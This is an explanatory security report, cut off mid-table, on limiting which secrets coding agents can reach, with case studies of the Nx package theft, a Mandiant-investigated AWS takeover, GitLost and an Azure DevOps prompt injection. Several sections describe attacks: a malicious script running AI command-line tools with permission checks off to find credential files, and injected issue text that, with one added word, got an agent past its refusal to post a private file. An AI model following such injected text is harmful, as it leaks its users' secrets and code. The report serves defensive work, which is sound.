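# Limiting the secrets a coding agent can reach: what it prevents and what it costs

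## What a coding agent can reach, and why limiting it helps

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and change code on a developer's machine or a build server. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. The developer types a request, such as fixing a failing test. The model responds with an action, the program around the model carries it out and returns the output to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished. Many of these actions need a secret, which is a value that grants access, such as a password, API key, token or private key. An agent that can use a secret can usually also read it, and could therefore leak it. Limiting an agent's secrets means setting up its environment so that it can reach fewer of them, and so that those it can reach grant less access and expire sooner.

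### How text turns an agent against its user

Most software keeps commands apart from data, but a language model receives both in the same form. As the Japanese company Findy explains in its guide to agent security, the user's request, files, issue bodies and tool responses all arrive as one stream of text, and the agent may act on any sentence that reads like an instruction, whoever wrote it. Prompt injection attacks exploit this by placing instructions in material the agent will read, such as an issue, a README or a web page, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, so the attacker needs no access to the developer's machine.

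Model makers train their models to resist prompt injection, with partial success. In its guide to deploying Claude Code securely, Anthropic describes its models as built to resist injection but still advises customers to add controls outside the model. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, cite a benchmark of ten defences in which none was robust, and conclude that no published defence fully prevents the attack. They work for Corvic AI, which sells a credential vault for agents, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but Anthropic's advice is consistent with it. A careful defender therefore assumes that some injections will succeed. The damage then depends on what the agent can read and whether it has an exfiltration channel, which is any route for sending data out of its environment to an attacker.

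### Why the agent has the developer's access

A developer usually starts an agent by typing its name into a terminal. The agent then runs under the developer's user account, receives a copy of the shell's environment variables (named values that a shell passes to the programs it starts), and can open any file that the account can open. Because the operating system checks permissions by account, it does not distinguish a command the developer wanted from one that came from a stranger's README.

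Agent makers add their own checks, but these leave gaps. In its Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the project folder, but Anthropic notes that a shell command, once the user approves it, can write anywhere the user's account can. Claude Code also has a sandbox, off by default, in which the operating system restricts what shell commands can do. Even with the sandbox on, commands can by default read the entire computer, including credential files, except for certain denied directories. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to withhold, so the user has to name each one. Hooks (commands that Claude Code triggers at set moments) and local MCP servers (helper programs that connect an agent to other services) run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

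Codex does somewhat more about environment variables. According to *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026), it passes the whole shell environment to the commands it runs, except variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. The filter checks only names, so a database password in a variable called DATABASE_URL would get through. Vaughan also describes tools that depend on GITHUB_TOKEN failing with an unclear authentication error because Codex had silently removed the variable.

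A coding agent's reach is everything its process can read or use, including secrets its work shouldn't require. This is wider than the permissions somebody deliberately gave it. In *AI Insider Threat*, McDaniel (2026) points out that even when a company sets up a carefully limited account for its agent, keys in .env files, logs and command-line sessions still let the agent act as someone else. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets.

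This is serious because many of these secrets are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them, with no further proof of identity. A thief who copies one can use it from another country, long after the agent's session has ended.

### Where the secrets lie

Developers leave secrets in more places than they tend to remember, and attackers know where to look. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers already know the secrets are on your developers' machines. Do you?* (2026), a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor, tried to collect SSH keys, .env files, cloud credentials, package tokens, tokens for the Vault secret manager and the open session of a password manager's command-line tool. A coding agent adds more places where secrets can be found.

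| Place | What usually lies there |
|---|---|
| Environment variables | Tokens and API keys, copied to every program the shell starts |
| .env files | Database passwords and service keys, often inside the project folder where the agent works |
| Cloud folders, such as the one for Amazon's AWS tools | Access keys to cloud accounts |
| The SSH folder | Private keys for servers and code hosts |
| The GitHub command-line login | A token that acts as the developer on GitHub |
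| Package-registry settings | Tokens that download or publish packages, for example on npm |
| Shell history and caches | Keys that someone once typed into a command |
| The agent's settings and login | Keys written into its configuration, and the credential for the agent's own account |
| The agent's transcripts | Copies of whatever its tools have read or printed |

The last row is the least familiar. Claude Code records each session on disk in plain text. Anthropic warns that if a tool reads a .env file or a command prints a credential, the value goes into that record, which only ordinary file permissions protect. By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days, but it keeps those from its desktop application indefinitely unless the user sets a limit. So a developer can delete the .env file and still have its contents on the machine. Codex can also keep a history file, which is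 in the same folder as the saved login, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, unless the user has put the login in the system keychain.

The best-known figure for how many secrets accumulate on developer laptops comes from a vendor's beta programme. In June 2026 GitGuardian launched a laptop scanner and published early-access data showing an average of 150 secrets per laptop, with thousands on some machines. Around 40% of the high and critical secrets were in AI tool directories and log files. Some accounts omit "high and critical". In the press release, which Express Computer reprinted, GitGuardian's chief executive Eric Fourrier refers to 40% of secrets, and McDaniel (2026), in *Compromised Credentials*, refers to 40% of laptop credentials. The narrower wording is safer. Because the 40% applies only to high and critical secrets, it can't be multiplied by 150 to get sixty secrets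 per laptop in AI folders. GitGuardian also counts AI directories together with log files, so the agents' own share could be smaller than 40%.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the numbers. GitGuardian doesn't give the number of laptops on its launch page, it sells the remedy, and the laptops belonged to organisations that had signed up for a secret scanner. Help Net Security, reporting the same 150, cautions that it is not a "universal prevalence estimate". A few extreme laptops can also raise the average a lot. One with 2,000 secrets adds 20 to the average for a hundred laptops. SecurityBrief UK reports a laptop at a European telecom company with about 2,000 secrets, of which GitGuardian classed ten as critical and found seven still valid against production systems. Those seven are a small fraction of the total, but each is a way into production. The 150 figure is good evidence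 that secrets accumulate unnoticed, but it gives little indication of how many an attacker could use.

### Why work on the secrets and not only on the exits

Blocking secrets on their way out requires closing every exfiltration channel, but an agent needs some open connections to do its work. *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, by the security vendor Formal, examines a development container with a firewall. A development container is an isolated environment, described by a file in the project, in which developers edit and run code apart from the host machine. Formal lists several ways credentials could still leave the container, all through ordinary services that the firewall permitted. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent can send data to any domain on a list of allowed domains. By default, the proxy that enforces the list in Anthropic's sandbox software also relies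 on the hostname the client supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so code inside the sandbox could potentially reach hosts that are not on the list. Researchers have kept finding new exfiltration channels through 2025 and 2026.

A key that was never in the agent's environment cannot leak from it by any route, even if a prompt injection succeeds completely. This is the main reason to limit secrets, because nobody knows every route by which data can leave, so a defender cannot be sure of blocking them all.

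Limiting what an agent can reach doesn't prevent every leak. The table above is long enough that a clean-up will probably miss something, and private source code can leak too, but an agent can't work on code it can't read. The argument for limiting access also covers only theft, not misuse, because an agent that never sees a key may still be able to make requests that use it. Kenney and colleagues rated threats before and after putting a vault between the agent and its credentials, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of one to five. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because the vault doesn't change what a token is allowed to do. The scores are their own judgements of the kind of product their employer sells, so the sizes of the drops mean little, but one would expect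 the first drop to be larger given how the vault works.

### What the practices change

The practices that follow from this argument are, in a line each:

- Narrowly scoped tokens permit a few actions on a few resources, such as reading one repository.
- Short-lived tokens expire by themselves within minutes or hours.
- OIDC federation lets a build server exchange a signed statement of which workload is running for a temporary credential, so that nobody has to store a permanent key there.
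- A secret manager stores secrets centrally and hands them out on request, in place of plain files.
- A development container without credentials gives the agent the project and leaves the developer's home folder outside.
- A credential-injecting proxy runs outside the agent's environment and adds the real credential to an outgoing request. In the web version of Claude Code, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes it, such a proxy checks that a push goes to the configured branch and then attaches the GitHub token.
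- A machine identity is an account that belongs to a program and not to a person, with its own permissions and log entries.

These controls change three different things. Containers, proxies and secret managers change which secrets the agent can reach. Scoped tokens and machine identities change scope, meaning the resources and actions a credential permits. Short-lived tokens and federation change how long a credential lasts. A setup that does well on one of these may still do badly on the others. If a secret manager gives the agent every secret it requests, those secrets are still in reach, and GitGuardian's *Developer laptops are the credential store attackers are picking through in 2026* (2026) describes agents that pull secrets from vaults and leave copies in logs. A machine identity with tight permissions achieves little if the agent can also reach the developer's own keys on the same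 laptop.

A token's maximum exposure in repository-hours is the number of repositories it can reach multiplied by the hours it stays valid. If an agent holds a GitHub token that is good for 40 repositories and 90 days (2,160 hours), the token exposes up to 40 × 2,160 = 86,400 repository-hours, compared with 1 for a token limited to one repository and one hour.

The ratio of 86,400 to 1 is an upper bound on the gain. To reach it, a thief would have to steal the long-lived token as soon as GitHub issued it, keep it until it expired without the owner revoking it, and have a use for every repository in every hour. A token stolen at a random moment has 45 days left on average. The ratio also treats all repositories as equally valuable and ignores the difference between read and write access.

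Fast attackers shrink the gain much further, but only the part that comes from lifetime. The 86,400 is a factor of 40 from scope times a factor of 2,160 from lifetime. In the Megalodon campaign, according to Help Net Security's *How security teams are getting credential visibility into developer endpoints* (2026), attackers planted backdoors in 5,500 GitHub repositories in six hours, or about 15 a minute. At that pace, 40 repositories take under three minutes. A thief with a single token might well be slower than a whole campaign, but even at a tenth of the pace would finish within an hour. Cutting the lifetime from 90 days to one hour then gains almost nothing, while cutting the scope from 40 repositories to one still gains the full factor of 40. *Compromised Credentials* adds that attackers have begun to use autonomous AI tools that find credentials, test their permissions and exploit them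 so fast that people have little time to intervene.

Short lifetimes help when an attacker finds a secret some time after it leaks. If a one-hour token ends up in a transcript that Claude Code keeps for 30 days, it is useless after the first hour. Long-lived secrets can keep working for years. Of the secrets from 2022 that were valid when GitGuardian found them, 64% still worked in January 2026. Expiry helps only if the attacker cannot also renew the token. An attacker who controls a process that can request a new token every hour effectively has a permanent one.

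### Hostile text and hostile code

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 involved two kinds of attacker, and a practice that stops one may do nothing against the other. In its March 2026 announcement on secrets sprawl, GitGuardian says both can turn secrets on a developer's machine into a risk to the whole organisation.

Hostile text can steer a coding agent only if the model follows it, and only within what the agent's tools and permissions allow. A permission prompt or a sandbox around the agent's commands may also stop the attack.

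In some attacks, hostile code is already running beside the agent, usually because the developer installed a poisoned package or editor extension. Help Net Security notes that such code inherits the trust of the machine it runs on. It opens files directly, so the model's training and the agent's permission prompts don't stop it. A boundary around the agent alone doesn't stop it either, because the code runs outside that boundary and can still read the home folder. The Nx package theft of August 2025 began this way, and the stolen tokens stayed valid for days. Protecting secrets from hostile code on a laptop requires keeping them off the laptop, limiting what each one can access, or having them expire before an attacker can use them.

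An injected instruction can lead an agent to install a hostile package. Help Net Security reports an attack in the other direction, in which the TrapDoor campaign spread through three package registries and planted files in the configuration of AI coding assistants to persist on the machine.

### Three verdicts

Judging a practice against an incident means asking how the harm would have differed if the victim had already had the practice in place, working as intended, and the attacker had done the same things. The harm is *prevented* if the credential used to do the damage would have been out of reach, expired or without the necessary permission. It is *reduced* if the attack would still have worked but on fewer resources or for a shorter time. It is *unchanged* if the attacker would have got the same result. Each verdict applies to one practice in one incident, because the same practice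 can prevent harm in one case and only reduce it or leave it unchanged in others.

Suppose a thief copies the token for 40 repositories and first uses it the next day, against all 40. A one-hour lifetime would have prevented the harm, and limiting the token to one repository would have reduced it. If the thief uses the token within five minutes, the one-hour lifetime doesn't help, but the narrower scope still does. Neither limit helps if the thief acts that quickly and wants only the one repository that the narrow token covers.

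## The Nx package theft of August 2025: tokens that stayed valid for days

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects, distributed through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account of the theft, puts its weekly installs at about six million. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published poisoned versions of Nx that copied secrets from the computers of people who installed them. Two days later somebody used the stolen GitHub tokens, most of which still worked, to make thousands of private repositories public. Nx and several security firms published times for most of these steps, so we can check how much a shorter token lifetime would have helped.

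### How the attacker got Nx's publishing token

The attack began with the token Nx used to publish its packages, which it stored in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs called workflows. On 21 August the Nx team added a workflow that checked the titles of pull requests, which are proposed changes that anyone can submit to a public repository. The workflow put the title straight into a shell command, so an attacker could write a title that ran as code. The team saw a warning on X and removed the workflow from the main branch the next day, but copies remained on older branches. According to Nx's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), the attacker probably opened a pull request against one of those branches.

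This workflow couldn't read the npm publishing token, but it had a temporary GitHub token that could write to the repository. The attacker used that GitHub token to start Nx's publishing workflow with an altered script, which sent out the npm token. Strumpflohner explains that GitHub made workflow tokens read-only by default for new repositories in February 2023 but didn't change the setting for existing ones, and Nx's repository still had the old default, which allowed write access.

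A read-only token would have stopped the attack at this step, but a shorter token lifetime wouldn't have. According to Nx's logs, the pull request was opened at 21:04 UTC on 24 August and the publishing run was deleted at 21:11. The attacker needed about seven minutes, so even a ten-minute token with write access would have lasted long enough.

The npm token is a different case, because the attacker held it for just over two days before using it. A token that expired within 24 hours would have been useless by then. But the old branches were still vulnerable to the same attack, so the attacker could have stolen a new token and used it immediately. Nx has since stopped storing a publishing token.

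### What the script took from each machine

The main malicious versions stayed on npm for just over four hours, from 22:32 UTC on 26 August to 02:44 the next morning. Each contained a script that npm runs automatically after installation. Some victims never chose to install Nx. The Nx Console extension fetched the latest version of Nx to check its version number, so opening an editor with the extension during those hours was enough to run the script. The extension itself was not malicious at the time, though Help Net Security described a malicious version of it in 2026.

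Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, took the script apart. On Linux and macOS it worked as follows:

1. It ran the GitHub command-line tool's own command for printing the developer's login token.
2. It copied npm's settings file, which can contain npm tokens, and every environment variable.
3. It started whichever of three AI command-line tools it found (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) with their permission checks switched off, and prompted them to list files likely to be of interest.
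4. It read the files on that list and added their contents to the haul.
5. It used the developer's GitHub token to create a public repository in the developer's own account, and uploaded everything there in encoded form.

Here hostile code started the AI tools and chose their settings, so a developer's habit of approving every action by hand gave no protection.

The upload depended on the GitHub token. Without a logged-in GitHub command-line tool, the script still collected secrets on the machine, but Gooding and colleagues say the upload might not finish. The cloud security firm Wiz suggests in *s1ngularity's Aftermath* that the attacker uploaded to GitHub to avoid running infrastructure that investigators could trace. This also let anybody download the stolen data until GitHub disabled the repositories at about 09:00 UTC on 27 August. They had been open for around eight hours by then, according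 to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025).

### How much the AI tools added

GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of the leak repositories, or about two per repository. One of the two would normally be the GitHub token used for the upload. Half of the secrets were still valid when GitGuardian published its analysis.

GitGuardian and Wiz disagree on how many victims had an AI tool the script could use. GitGuardian puts the share at 33% of machines and Wiz at roughly 50% of victims, and neither explains the gap. Their figures for how often the AI step worked are closer. GitGuardian found that the script targeted AI tools on 366 systems, and only 95 of them (26%) produced the requested file list. Wiz says the AI step led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases.

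GitGuardian attributes the low number to models refusing the request, and calls this a valuable if unintentional security control. In Wiz's breakdown, refusal looks like only one of several causes. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, too few to explain a failure rate of about three quarters. Some tools had no credit left or no working login. Almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because Gemini is limited by default to the folder it is working in. In many other cases the tool searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 files of no value. The attacker also changed the prompt between versions, and a version that presented the request as an authorised security test led to more refusals.

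When the AI step worked, it produced many files but few secrets. Wiz examined over 20,000 stolen files from 225 users and found fewer than 100 unique valid secrets in them. GitGuardian counted over 1,100 valid secrets in all the stolen data. The firms used different samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the AI tools contributed less than a tenth of the valid secrets and the script collected the rest with a few ordinary commands.

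A count of secrets could understate the damage, because most of the secrets the AI tools found were keys for cloud platforms and AI services, and one cloud key can be worth more than many other credentials. The attack also used the AI tools of August 2025, and a newer model might search better or refuse more often. But a developer who had uninstalled every AI tool the day before would still have lost their GitHub token, npm settings and environment variables.

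### What the stolen GitHub tokens opened

The larger loss came on 28 August. From about 16:00 UTC until about 02:00 the next morning, somebody, possibly not the original attacker, used leaked GitHub tokens to rename private repositories and make them public. Wiz counted at least 480 affected accounts, two thirds of them organisations, and over 6,700 repositories. GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories. Neither firm explains the difference, but GitGuardian used GitHub's event feed, which records each repository that becomes public, and may have caught repositories that Wiz missed.

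Developers leave secrets in private code as well as on their laptops. GitGuardian detected 82,901 secrets in 2,399 of the exposed repositories. Of these secrets, 11,168 were valid, about ten times the roughly 1,100 valid secrets from the original theft. Wiz counted fewer exposed repositories but also reports thousands of valid credentials in them.

Wiz told The Hacker News (2025) that the attackers exposed the repositories with only a small subset of the tokens that still worked. Making a repository private again didn't fully undo the damage. Kurmi (2025) reports in *s1ngularity* that the attackers also copied organisations' repositories into compromised users' accounts, where the copies could survive after the owner had secured the original.

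### How long the tokens stayed valid

Wiz tested the leaked GitHub tokens repeatedly over the following days.

| When (UTC) | Leaked GitHub tokens still valid |
|---|---|
| Morning of 28 August, over 24 hours after GitHub took down the leak | Almost 90% |
| Evening of 29 August | Almost 80% |
| After GitHub's mass revocation, which came by the evening of 30 August | Roughly 5% |

The exposure of private repositories happened between the first two measurements, when at least three quarters of the tokens worked. GitHub's mass revocation disabled about 15 of every 16 tokens that still worked, but only after the exposure had ended.

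The share of stolen tokens that still worked fell by roughly ten percentage points between the first two measurements, which were about a day and a half apart. At that pace, more than half would still have worked a week after the theft if GitHub had not intervened.

Many owners didn't know about the theft. The leak repositories sat in developers' personal accounts, where their employers' logs didn't show them. Wiz contacted over 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said they hadn't known they were affected. GitHub's clean-up may have made the theft harder to notice, because it removed the strange repository that a developer might have spotted. Nx told people in its advisory to check their security log, since GitHub might already have deleted the repository. Developers who did know still had to revoke the login. According to Gooding and colleagues, the only way to do this for the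 command-line tool was to withdraw its authorisation in GitHub's settings.

Automatic safeguards didn't stop the stolen tokens from staying valid for days. GitHub says it automatically revokes valid tokens pushed to public repositories. The Nx script pushed thousands of tokens to such repositories, but it had encoded its uploads, which probably hid the tokens from GitHub's scanner. GitHub also revokes OAuth tokens, the kind its command-line tool uses, after a year without use, so they don't expire for a developer who uses the tool regularly.

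### How GitHub issues and renews short-lived tokens

One of GitHub's short-lived tokens is the installation token, which lasts one hour and belongs to a program. An organisation registers the program as a GitHub App and installs it on the repositories it should reach. The program then uses its private key to request a token, and requests another when that one expires. Microsoft's *Identify supported Access Tokens* confirms the one-hour limit and the need to install the app first. *GitHub App Authentication for the GitHub Agent* (Aradhyula, 2026) describes an AI agent that can now use these tokens, renewed automatically every 60 minutes, instead of personal tokens that somebody had to replace every month.

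The other kind acts on behalf of a person and lasts eight hours. It comes with a refresh token, a second secret used only to obtain new access tokens. The refresh token lasts six months, according to GitHub's *Refreshing user access tokens*. When the access token expires, the program sends the refresh token to GitHub and gets a new pair. GitHub (2020) introduced expiring tokens for GitHub Apps. Only in August 2026 did GitHub (2026) extend them to OAuth apps, the category that includes its own command-line tool. New OAuth apps now use expiring tokens by default, while existing ones have to opt in.

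GitHub's command-line tool followed on 21 October 2026, in version 2.103.0, as an optional preview. According to GitHub's notes for that version, copied in Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the tool stores the refresh token alongside the access token and renews the login whenever needed. The developers hit by the Nx script in August 2025 therefore had no such option for their ordinary login, and could have avoided a long-lived token only by setting up their GitHub access in some other way.

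Both kinds of token leave one longer-lived secret in place, either the app's private key or the user's refresh token, and it matters a lot where that secret is stored. An organisation can keep an app's private key on a server, and Aradhyula lists a secrets manager for it as a requirement for production use. A refresh token for the command-line tool has to be on the developer's machine, because the tool renews the login from there.

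### Setting one hour and eight hours against the clock

Suppose every victim had used GitHub tokens that expired after one hour or eight hours, and the attackers had done exactly what they did.

| Event | Time (UTC) | One-hour token | Eight-hour token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script uploads the secrets | During the script's run, from 22:32 on 26 August | Works | Works |
| Leak is open to anyone | About eight hours, until 09:00 on 27 August | Works for an hour at most | Could work for most of this time |
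| Private repositories become public | 16:00 on 28 August to 02:00 on 29 August | Expired | Expired |
| One organisation's repositories appear in public | From the evening of 31 August | Expired | Expired |

Either lifetime would have prevented the exposure of private repositories on 28 August. The latest upload in GitGuardian's data came on the afternoon of 27 August, about a day before the exposure began, so even the newest stolen token would have expired many hours earlier. A stolen token could still have been valid if the malicious package had run again later from a local copy, which Wiz warned could happen. The exposure accounted for most of the valid secrets that leaked, so preventing it would have been a big gain.

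The gain from short-lived tokens depends on the attackers having waited to use them. By Wiz's early count, the attackers published over 5,500 repositories in about ten hours, using a script that handled one at a time, or about nine a minute. Wiz's final figures average around 14 repositories per affected account, so someone who watched for new leak repositories and used each token straight away could have exposed a typical victim's repositories in under two minutes. The worst-hit organisation, with over 700 repositories, would have taken about 75 minutes. A one-hour token would have protected some of those repositories, and an eight-hour token none.

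Neither lifetime would have stopped the original upload, which needed only a token that was valid at that moment, even one with ten minutes left. The other stolen secrets would still have leaked, each with the lifetime its issuer had set. When Wiz published its follow-up, almost 100 of the stolen npm tokens, over 40%, still worked. Attackers could have used any of them to try to publish another poisoned package, and shorter-lived GitHub tokens would not have changed that. Narrower scope would have done more to stop the upload. The script could not have uploaded the secrets with a GitHub token that lacked permission to create repositories, although an attacker who expected such tokens could have written it differently.

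It is harder to judge whether short-lived tokens would have prevented the events of 31 August. Wiz saw two compromised users upload over 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation, with names ending in "_bak". The names suggest that somebody had copied the repositories earlier, possibly while the tokens still worked. If so, short-lived tokens would have prevented the uploads only if they had expired before the copying, and nobody has published when that happened.

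The Nx script got its token by running the tool's command for printing it. In GitHub's new preview version, that command first renews the token if necessary, so a thief who runs it always gets a working token, however long ago the developer last logged in. A script that runs only once, as the Nx script did, would get a single token with at most one full lifetime left, and that token would still have expired by 28 August. Expiry gives little protection against malicious code that stays on the machine or a thief who also copies the refresh token.

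### One victim: from a GitHub token to control of an AWS account

Most victims of the Nx theft appear only in security firms' counts, but Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* for the first half of 2026 describes day by day what happened to one company. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated the case. The company lost control of its Amazon Web Services (AWS) account within 72 hours, although the credentials used to get into it were temporary.

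They came from OIDC federation (OIDC stands for OpenID Connect), the exchange of a signed statement for a temporary credential. With GitHub and AWS it works like this:

1. An administrator configures the AWS account to accept statements that GitHub has signed, and creates a role, which is a set of permissions that a program can take on for a limited time.
2. The administrator gives the role a trust policy, which specifies whose statements AWS should accept, for example only those from one repository and one branch.
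3. When a workflow runs, it obtains a signed statement from GitHub that names the repository, the branch and the workflow.
4. The workflow sends the statement to AWS, which checks the signature and compares the details with the trust policy.
5. If they match, AWS returns temporary credentials for the role, which expire after an hour by default.
6. A separate permission policy determines what those credentials can do.

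This is a real improvement on a stored key. Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, re-tested 10,616 complete AWS key pairs that had leaked in public, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* (August 2026) reports that 88% still worked. They included 768 corporate keys with full administrator rights. The sample contained only keys that worked when Truffle Security first found them, so the 88% doesn't describe all leaked keys. A temporary credential leaked in the same places would have stopped working the same day.

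At the victim company, an employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension, which triggered an update that ran the malicious script. The script stole a personal access token, a GitHub token that users create by hand, and uploaded it to a public repository. Later that day, an unidentified group made its first unauthorised requests to the company's GitHub environment. Two days after the theft, a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 began exploring that environment with a tool that runs malicious workflows to extract secrets from build systems. The group obtained the credentials of a GitHub service account that the company's automation used.

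On the third day UNC6426 used the service account to request temporary AWS credentials through the federation. The company had a role that let its workflows deploy infrastructure with CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates resources from a template. UNC6426 used that role to deploy a template whose only purpose was to create a new role with full administrator rights. With those rights the group read files in the company's cloud storage, shut down production servers and databases, and decrypted application keys. It also made all the company's internal GitHub repositories public. The company noticed three days after the initial theft and quickly removed the group's access.

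The AWS check in step 4 worked as designed. The signed statement was genuine because the request came through the company's own GitHub environment. Federation verifies which workflow made the request, but not whether an employee or an intruder with a stolen account started it.

A stricter trust policy might have helped. If AWS had accepted statements only from a protected branch, where a second person has to approve changes, UNC6426 would have needed to get its workflow onto that branch first. A policy that accepted any branch would have allowed a workflow on a newly created one. Google blames "overly permissive trust" in automated pipelines but doesn't publish the victim's policy, so it is unclear how strict it was.

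Google says the role was too permissive and recommends that a deployment account which only updates existing infrastructure should not be able to create new CloudFormation deployments. It also advises against standing permission to create roles or attach policies to them, and says that without that permission the attacker's path would have been "significantly delayed or blocked entirely". The second recommendation seems more important, because an update to an existing deployment can also add new resources, including roles.

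The short life of the AWS credentials didn't protect against the attack, because UNC6426 needed them only long enough to create the administrator role, which had no expiry date. The group could also have requested new temporary credentials for as long as it held the GitHub service account. The same edition of Google's report describes a similar case, in which a group called UNC4899 stole a service account's token and installed a backdoor to get around the token's expiry. UNC4899 then found a permanent database password in an environment variable and stole several million dollars in cryptocurrency.

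The conclusion about short lifetimes is unchanged for the AWS credentials, but it is different for the GitHub token the attack began with. UNC6426 began exploring two days after the theft, by which time a one-hour or eight-hour token would have expired, so the attack as Google describes it would have failed at that point. However, there were also requests on the day of the theft, which may have come within eight hours. Google doesn't say what they achieved, and if they yielded another credential, the first token would have expired too late.

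Narrower AWS permissions would have kept UNC6426 from making itself administrator, but it would still have had whatever the deployment role legitimately allowed. It also had enough access on GitHub to publish the company's internal code, which no AWS setting could have prevented. Google recommends personal access tokens that expire soon and cover only specific repositories. Here, the expiry would have shut out UNC6426 on the third day, and the narrow scope would have limited what the unidentified group could reach on the first.

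## GitLost and the Azure DevOps injection: agents allowed to read too many repositories

The Nx attackers copied tokens from their victims' machines and used them elsewhere. In July 2026, security researchers described two attacks in which nobody copies a token. The attacker writes text that an agent reads, and the agent then uses its existing access to fetch private material. A short-lived token helps little against this, because the agent holds a valid one whenever it is working. The number of repositories the token gives access to matters much more.

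### GitLost: a public issue and a private file

GitHub Agentic Workflows, in preview since February 2026, lets a team describe an automated job in plain English. GitHub's software turns the description into a GitHub Actions workflow. A model such as Claude or Copilot does the job whenever a chosen event happens, such as someone assigning an issue.

In July 2026, Sasi Levi's *GitLost* showed how an outsider could turn such a job against the organisation running it. Levi leads research at Noma Security, which sells security products for AI agents. The workflow started when somebody assigned an issue, gave the model the issue's title and body, and let it reply in a public comment. The workflow could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

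Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository, disguised as a sales executive's list of follow-ups from a customer meeting. One item asked what a file in a private repository contained. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public reply.

An outsider can open an issue on a public repository but normally can't assign it, so the attack also needs the organisation to assign the issue. Levi writes that an automation did this, while MCP Directory's *GitLost*, an analysis of the public workflow files, reports that the researchers assigned it themselves. Levi also reports the same result with other triggers, so an organisation shouldn't rely on the assignment step for protection.

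GitHub ran the agent in a sandbox behind a network firewall. The agent couldn't write to GitHub directly. It could only propose a comment, which one job scanned for signs of an attack and another posted. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the model refused the hidden request when it stood alone, but complied once the researchers added a single connecting word that made it look like part of the existing task. Levi says the model rephrased its answer when it should have refused, and MCP Directory thinks the word also got past the scanning job. None of GitHub's defences compared the text of the comment with the contents of private repositories.

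The workflow file declared read-only permissions for the workflow's own repository only. MCP Directory concludes that the agent reached the private repository through a separate, broader token, which the researchers had configured for the MCP server that connects the agent to GitHub. A gateway outside the agent's container held this token, so the agent never saw it. The private file became public even though GitHub had kept the credential away from the agent and made it read-only, two of the practices this report examines.

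### Whose mistake it was, and whether anyone has exploited it

Several developers objected on the researchers' issue page that this was not a vulnerability in GitHub, because Noma had created a token with access to private repositories and given it to an agent that answers strangers. One of them quoted GitHub's documentation, which tells users to grant access to the minimum set of repositories. MCP Directory accepts the facts but replies that any demonstration has to set up the condition it demonstrates. It guesses that many organisations have a similar setup because a single organisation-wide credential is convenient.

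The critics are right that somebody has to choose the dangerous setting. GitLost shows what follows from that choice but not how many organisations have made it, and MCP Directory's guess isn't backed by a count. Expert Insights notes that Noma ran the test on its own repositories, not a real organisation's. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, knew of no confirmed exploitation as of 7 September.

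Attackers are trying the general method, though. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that it had seen injection attempts in public repositories whose workflows used AI tools from several vendors. Some attackers hid their text in a part of the GitHub issue that the browser doesn't display but the model reads. Microsoft advises treating any workflow as high-risk if it processes untrusted GitHub content and has access to secrets, file-reading tools or a way to communicate outward.

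GitHub's response was limited. Before publishing, Noma told GitHub about the problem and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. In July, The Next Web's *GitLost* reported that GitHub hadn't added the note or answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, from the security vendor Kiteworks, says that GitHub did update its documentation after the disclosure. Both accounts could be correct if the update came later. Forkast lists GitHub's recommended mitigations, which include limiting agent tokens to single repositories and restricting what public-facing workflows can write. MCP Directory found no code fix when it published its analysis.

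### Azure DevOps: an agent with a developer's permissions

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026), published on 22 July, describes a prompt injection that works through Microsoft's official MCP server for the service. An attacker hides instructions in a pull request. When a developer's AI assistant reads the pull request, the instructions can make the assistant use the developer's permissions to access sensitive information without the reviewer noticing.

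In GitLost, somebody had decided which token the agent should have. In the Azure DevOps injection, the agent gets all of the developer's access, which nobody granted with an agent in mind. Developers tend to collect access as they move between projects and rarely ask to have it removed. A developer with access to 60 repositories might open two in a normal week, but an injected instruction can send the agent to any of the 60.

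In May 2025 the software developer Simon Willison had already described a similar attack on agents that used GitHub's MCP server with their user's own access. When a user asked Claude to look at the issues in a public repository, hostile instructions in one of them led the agent to open a public pull request that revealed the names of the user's private repositories. Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. *GitInject* (2026), a study of agents on build servers, finds all three in typical setups, where the agent has a GitHub token, reads strangers' pull requests and issues, and can post comments that others see.

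### What GitHub's tokens can be limited to

Limiting an agent to one repository requires a type of token that can express that limit. GitHub has three main types.

| Token | Repositories it opens | Actions it permits | Whom it acts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token | Every repository its owner can reach | Broad categories; reading private code comes with permission to change it | The person |
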